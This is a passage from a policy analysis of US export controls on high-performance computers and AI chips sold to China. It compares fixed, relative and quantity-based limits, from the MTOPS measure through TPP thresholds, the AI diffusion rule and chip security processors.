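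The 1998 act also made it harder to abandon MTOPS, because it defined the notification level in that unit. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending controls on computer hardware of this kind, but he kept them because the act required them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Commerce Department said that replacing MTOPS would require changing the law. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

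### Were the increases justified?

GAO concluded in 2000 that controls on individual computers were ineffective because computers could be linked into clusters, and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of performance. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the processor could get data from memory. GAO also objected to how presidents had justified raising the limit. The president's August 2000 report to Congress discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, the new limit. Of those 172 uses, 47 ran on computers between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one.

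The increase to 190,000 had an even weaker basis. The president's report named ten companies that would make 32-processor Itanium servers widely available in early 2002. When GAO contacted them that spring, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and the rest had no plans to. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it and had not studied foreign supply itself. There was also little sign of lost business, since exporters had filed only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001, and Commerce had approved all but one.

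Defense Department officials said the market and their ability to control sales, not military uses, had determined the new limit. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's military computing needs. Under the two-line test, the limit was now far above the upper line for most uses. That would have been unavoidable if sales of the machines could not be controlled, but the survey of the ten companies suggests that in early 2002 they could be.

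The State Department replied that clusters had already made the controls ineffective, which is close to what the auditors had said in 2000. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance computer. Even if the old limit could not prevent some military work, it still made that work slower and less reliable. The increase therefore looks premature, though perhaps only by a year or two.

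### The change to weighted teraflops

In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It had agreed on the new measure with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. According to the rule in the Federal Register, CTP had two main faults. Cheap processors had gained fast arithmetic on short numbers for video and sound, which inflated their scores by up to a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and tended to get closer to their theoretical speed.

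APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

with speeds in trillions of operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 WT. An ordinary computer reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. US agencies had also considered counting processors or including memory and interconnect bandwidth, but found these options hard to define or too dependent on companies' confidential data.

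The agencies chose 0.75 WT partly because China already had clusters of ordinary computers on the list of the world's 500 fastest machines. President Bush sent Congress the required report on February 3, 2006, and the rule took effect 80 days later. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Bush's report again did not fully meet the 1998 act's requirements.

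Amendments repeatedly raised the limit even after regulators adopted a better formula. One amendment raised it from 29 WT to 70 WT, which is 93 times the original level.

The new formula was also a poor measure of AI chips. The agencies had excluded arithmetic on short numbers because it exaggerated a machine's value for scientific work, but AI depends on that arithmetic. An H800 performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so at the lower weight it counts for 0.3 WT. It would take more than 230 H800s to reach 70 WT.

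### How AI chips differ

The older limits applied to machines that many companies could build from mass-produced processors. The ten companies in the president's 2001 report came from the United States, Japan, France and Germany, and chipmakers expected to make some of the processors at a rate of tens of thousands per month. Leading AI chips are designed by only a few companies and made in only a few factories. A data-center chip can therefore remain controllable for longer than an Itanium server could, even if it sells in large numbers, although the situation for gaming cards is closer to that of the older computers.

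Clusters are a bigger problem for export controls on AI chips than they were for controls on computers in 2000. Experts then disagreed about whether a cluster could replace a large machine, but developers now train every leading AI model on a cluster. The auditors' objection to controlling machines one at a time also applies to limits on individual chips.

The government's aim has also changed. In the 1990s it tried to balance exports against military risk, and it generally raised the limit once it thought ordinary products had made the old one unenforceable. The 2022 chip controls were part of a policy of keeping the widest possible lead over China. That policy has no equivalent of the upper line, because more computing helps China catch up even after it has enough for any particular weapon.

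## Fixed, relative and quantity limits compared

### A fixed limit and the largest possible lead

The policy of keeping the widest possible lead dates from a speech on September 16, 2022, three weeks before BIS announced the first version of 3A090. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) rejected the older "sliding scale" for advanced logic and memory chips, which so many other technologies depend on, in favor of "as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls under President Obama, calls the speech a "transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

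A fixed limit serves that aim with few revisions. The 4,800 limit was 30% of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the H100, in October 2022, and it is 3.4% of Rubin's. The gap widened without BIS changing the number, and widening it is the purpose of Sullivan's policy. BIS needs to revise the rule only when a vendor finds a way around it, as Nvidia did with the H800's slow links and the H20's fast memory. Supporters expected such revisions too. After the one in October 2023, a commentator at CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, wrote that export controls "will remain a moving target".

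The 4,800 TPP limit is not tied to what China can make. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000. The rule therefore stops American companies from selling data-center chips that are slower, on paper, than one Chinese buyers can order at home, and it sends those buyers to Huawei.

However, it does so only if Huawei has a chip to sell. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand. While the shortage lasts, an American chip sold to China adds to the country's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip, and the fixed limit still holds China back. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

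### Limits tied to American chips

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came close to bringing back the sliding scale on July 15, 2025, when he defended the return of the H20. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) quotes him telling CNBC that the United States doesn't sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips: "I think fourth best is where we've come out."

A relative limit keeps the American lead steady, and nobody has to amend it when a new chip comes out. It also gives Chinese developers a reason to stay with Nvidia's software, since the chips they can buy keep getting better. The table shows what would have happened if the United States had let China buy chips two generations behind Nvidia's best.

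| Year | Best Nvidia chip | TPP | Gap with a limit of 4,800 | Chip two generations behind | TPP | Gap with a two-generation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 | 15,824 | 3.3 times | V100 | 2,000 | 7.9 times |
| 2024 | B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | A100 | 4,992 | 7.2 times |
| 2026 | Rubin | 140,000 | 29 times | H100 | 15,824 | 8.8 times |

Under the two-generation rule, the permitted TPP would have risen almost eightfold in four years, about as fast as the TPP of the best American chip. The rule would have been stricter than the fixed limit in 2022 and nearly the same by 2024. Today it would allow more than three times as much. Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, should ship in 2028, and the rule would then allow China to buy the B200.

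A limit set as a percentage of the leading chip's performance also rises as chips improve. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) mentions "a 50% reduction from the leading edge" as one possible standard. That would have set the limit at a TPP of 28,000 when the B300 was the leading chip, and would set it at 70,000 now that Rubin is. China could then buy a chip 25% faster than the best one American companies had in 2025.

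Defenders of a sliding scale can answer that a delay matters a lot in a field that moves this fast. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so China would get each chip about four years late. If the computing used to train leading models kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow 625-fold in that time. But a buyer can make up for part of the delay by buying more chips, and some dangers don't depend on who is ahead. If a certain amount of computing is enough to build a model that helps design weapons, a sliding scale only delays when China can build one.

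A limit based on a chip's rank can also shift. In February 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) described the H200, which Washington had just agreed to license, as Nvidia's second most advanced chip. It was second only if the B200 and B300 counted as one. In April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026), Lutnick promised not to sell China "our best chips". In nine months, the official position had moved from selling China the fourth-best chip to selling it anything but the best, while the TPP of the best licensable chip rose from 2,368 to about 21,000. A vendor can change the ranking on its own, because each new top model moves the older ones down a place.

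Lutnick's second reason for selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark may have backfired. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and pushed harder to replace foreign chips. Fortune (2025) treated reports of their displeasure as unconfirmed. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to negotiate for better chips. Beijing has since held back most H200s as well, so it is either holding out for Blackwell or serious about self-reliance, and both possibilities count against Lutnick's reason.

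### Limits tied to Chinese chips

In the same interview, Lutnick said he wanted to stay one step ahead of what China can build, which is a different standard from fourth best. The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than Huawei's best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C, but had somewhat more memory bandwidth.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee, proposed a more exact version. In July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had asked for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese chips. In the August letter, this became a "rolling technical threshold". Each year the intelligence agencies would assess China's chips, and BIS would set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. American companies could sell chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China makes "at a commercially relevant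 scale". The same limits would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

Moolenaar argued that selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American hardware, but that chips even moderately better than China's own would undermine American AI companies. A slightly better chip would keep customers away from Huawei and give China little more than it could make itself.

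To set the limits, BIS would first have to choose a Chinese chip for comparison. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the speeds Huawei announced for its next chips, and the TPP in the table is calculated from those speeds. Epoch AI estimates the output.

| Huawei chip | Date | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3,200 | 430,000 |
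| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 320,000 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 16,000 | 9,600 | – |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 32,000 | 14,400 | – |

*The 910C's TPP is a calculation from Epoch AI's estimates of output.*

The letter doesn't define a marginal improvement. If it means 10% and the benchmark is Huawei's 950DT, the limits are a TPP of 8,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,400 GB/s, and American companies could sell the H20 and the A100 but not the H200. If the benchmark is instead the 950PR, which uses the same processor with slower memory, the bandwidth limit falls to 1,760 GB/s and they couldn't sell the H20 either. Huawei makes more than twice as many of the 950PR as the 950DT, so an official could defend either choice.

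The 910C has the highest TPP of the chips Huawei makes now, but it is a doubtful measure of what China can produce. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) pointed out in December that its critical parts came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. A threshold based on the 910C would let China import more powerful chips because of parts it had smuggled or stockpiled.

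Data sheets also give little information about quality. The 910C's listed arithmetic speed is 79% of the H100's, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed 60% as well. A limit set from the 910C's TPP would therefore be about 30% too high. The main reason is Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and failed, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

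Huawei's lag behind Nvidia depends on the measure used. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 has about 7 times the Ascend 950's peak arithmetic speed, but only 3.4 times as much per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Production volume is even harder to estimate. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, perhaps partly because it included chips with foreign parts. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips with a total TPP equal to that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the total TPP it expects from Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate equivalent to only 220,000 to 570,000 H100s. Other Chinese companies complicate the count, and Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and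 Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Cambricon is also gaining share.

Some companies would benefit if officials got the benchmark wrong. If officials overrated Huawei's chips, Nvidia could sell better chips and Chinese AI companies could buy them. Huawei has conflicting incentives, because it wants to impress customers but would face stronger competition if Washington believed its claims.

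Officials may have made this kind of mistake already. According to press reports that the committee quotes, the White House approved the H200 partly because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. But CloudMatrix has 384 chips and the NVL72 has 72. Two systems can perform equally even if one uses much worse chips, and a country short of chips can't build many systems that each need five times as many.

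The threshold could also move abruptly. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. If the chip has the speed Huawei announced in 2025, the TPP limit would double within months, and the H200, with a TPP of 15,824, would be under it. Basing an annual assessment on actual production would keep an announcement alone from changing the limit, but it would require a rule for how many chips are enough.

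### Limits on total quantity

None of these limits restricts how many chips China can buy. In his letter, Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposed a second limit, which would cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's. Both imported chips and those made in China would count towards the cap.

The proposal is unclear about whether the cap, 10% of the American total, covers all the chips China has or only those it adds each year. If all chips count, the cap would be 7.5% of the world's AI computing power, since the committee put the American share at about 75%. In the 2025 survey behind that figure, China had about 15%, already twice the cap, so BIS could approve nothing. If only new chips count and the United States adds the equivalent of 20 million H100s in a year, China could add the equivalent of 2 million. After Huawei's 880,000, that leaves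 room for about 7.5 million H20s, nearly six times what Chinese companies ordered in early 2025.

BIS had tried limits on quantity in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI diffusion rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies had no cap. China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed under a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, each got a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. The rule was meant to keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries, and to prevent China from getting access to chips through other countries.

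The cap of 790 million TPP equaled about 49,900 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington, and data-center operators that met strict security conditions could get separate allowances. Small orders did not count toward the national cap, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP, or 1,700 H100s, per buyer each year.

The caps never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Huawei could not meet demand in China at the time, so there was little danger that capped countries would turn to it, as critics also feared. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence of a large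 AI data center outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

A national total, like the remote-access limit of November 2026, is hard to avoid by redesigning chips, because chipmakers gain nothing by keeping a chip just below the 4,800 threshold or by splitting one chip into two.

A quantity limit still leaves vendors some room to design around it. The diffusion rule counted only chips in 3A090, so a vendor could sell slower ones without using up a country's allowance. A total in TPP also leaves out memory. If the H20 had counted, an allowance of 790 million TPP would have covered about 334,000 H20s, with 5.6 times the total memory bandwidth of the H200s it would have covered. A country that mainly wanted to run models would have chosen the H20.

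Under quantity limits, however, avoidance mostly shifts from the chip's design to the number of chips counted. Buyers can set up several companies to use the exemption for small orders, rent chips in another country or smuggle them. To enforce the limits, BIS would need to know who has every chip, which is much harder than checking a chip's specifications on a data sheet.

A quantity limit also goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and at that rate it would produce one country's three-year allowance in about 19 hours. Number formats also affect the cap, which would allow 36% fewer B300s than B200s because of the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. However, the diffusion rule put an end date on its numbers, so BIS would have had to set new ones for 2028.

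Limits set as a share of a total last longer because they adjust automatically as chips improve. For the biggest American cloud companies, the diffusion rule used percentages instead of TPP. Each company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. The cap on H200 sales is similarly set at half of American shipments. However, percentage limits also let the permitted amount grow as fast as the American total.

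### Letters and broad definitions

BIS can also restrict chips without publishing a threshold by writing to companies directly, as it did in August 2022 and April 2025. These letters take effect immediately, so Chinese buyers can't stockpile beforehand the way Huawei did with high-bandwidth memory.

In practice, letters have not always been fast. The government took 17 months to restrict the H20 by letter after the chip became publicly known in November 2023, whereas BIS wrote and published the rule that caught the A800 and H800 in about a year. The H20 letter was delayed by the decision to restrict the chip, which a quicker procedure does not speed up.

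Controls imposed by letter leave companies much less certain about the limits, as Nvidia found with the H20. This could be useful while the limits are unknown, because a company may stay further below them. The effect ended as soon as the numbers became known, and Nvidia designed its next card to fall just under them.

A broad definition might last longer. For example, BIS could control any chip "functionally equivalent" to the H100, whatever its specifications. This would have caught the H800, which DeepSeek used about as productively as Meta used the H100. The H20 is much harder to classify because it is faster than the H100 at generating text for a single user but much slower at training. Whether the two are equivalent depends on the task, and exporters would have to guess which task BIS had in mind. BIS could publish standard tasks and a minimum score. That score would be a better measure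 than TPP, but vendors could still design around it.

Officials can also use discretion to loosen controls as well as tighten them. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July without amending any rule. Companies and enforcement officials can plan more easily for a strict limit than for one that may disappear after a trade negotiation.

### Do hardware limits work at all?

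*Whack-a-Chip*, the 2024 paper on Tencent's use of the H20, calls hardware controls futile. In it, Gupta and colleagues examined the code Tencent published with its Hunyuan-Large model. The training scripts use a communications library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a 16-bit format Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a method of moving data directly between chips, which Nvidia reserves for data-center products. This evidence fits an A100 or H100 equally well, so the identification of the H20 depends on Tencent's own statement.

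They also found that Tencent used restricted A100s for an image model in 2024, and that a team apparently from Tencent used eight restricted H100s for a video-game model. The A100s may have been in China since before the controls. The H100s can't have been legally exported to China, but renting them abroad was allowed.

Tencent's success with Hunyuan-Large is only weak evidence that the limit makes no difference. The model has 52 billion active parameters and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At peak 16-bit speed, this would take about 610,000 chip-hours on H100s and 4.1 million on H20s. Tencent could devote that much chip time to one model, but a company that has to do so for every model will train fewer or smaller ones.

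Most of the software methods on the paper's list are not specific to China either. Hunyuan-Large used DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, and American developers also use mixtures of experts and 16-bit arithmetic. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue more generally, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, who therefore stays ahead. This answers the futility argument if the aim is to keep a lead, but less well if the aim is to keep some dangerous ability out of reach. Aarne and Petrie expect the countries with more computing power to use it for better defences, but those defences would have to be ready in time.

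Their verdict on the October 2023 limits is nearly the opposite of the one in *Whack-a-Chip*. They think the new definition covered the relevant chips, so widespread smuggling replaced legal avoidance. The smuggling supports their view, because few people would pay extra and risk prosecution for restricted chips if software could make up for slower ones. Even DeepSeek, the company best known for getting the most out of weak hardware, was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to a December 2025 report cited by Moolenaar's committee. DeepSeek has also said repeatedly that its biggest constraint is computing power.

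But companies continued to avoid the limits legally after 2023. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to fit under the new limits, just before Aarne and Petrie published in April 2025. The 2023 definition made training more expensive by limiting arithmetic speed, but it didn't limit memory bandwidth.

*Whack-a-Chip* proposes monitoring what AI models can do instead of monitoring chips. The US government would pick the uses of AI that threaten public safety, write tests for them and keep the tests up to date, and train its own models on limited hardware to see what China could do. This would show how much a given limit holds China back, which TPP can't, but it would not itself restrict anyone.

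Aarne and Petrie favor a security processor on each AI chip that can prove how the owner is using the chip. The processor could also shut the chip down if the owner moves it to another country or fails to renew an operating licence. This would help with smuggling, which performance limits do not address. Governments would still need a threshold to decide which chips must carry the processor, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to renegotiate it continually.
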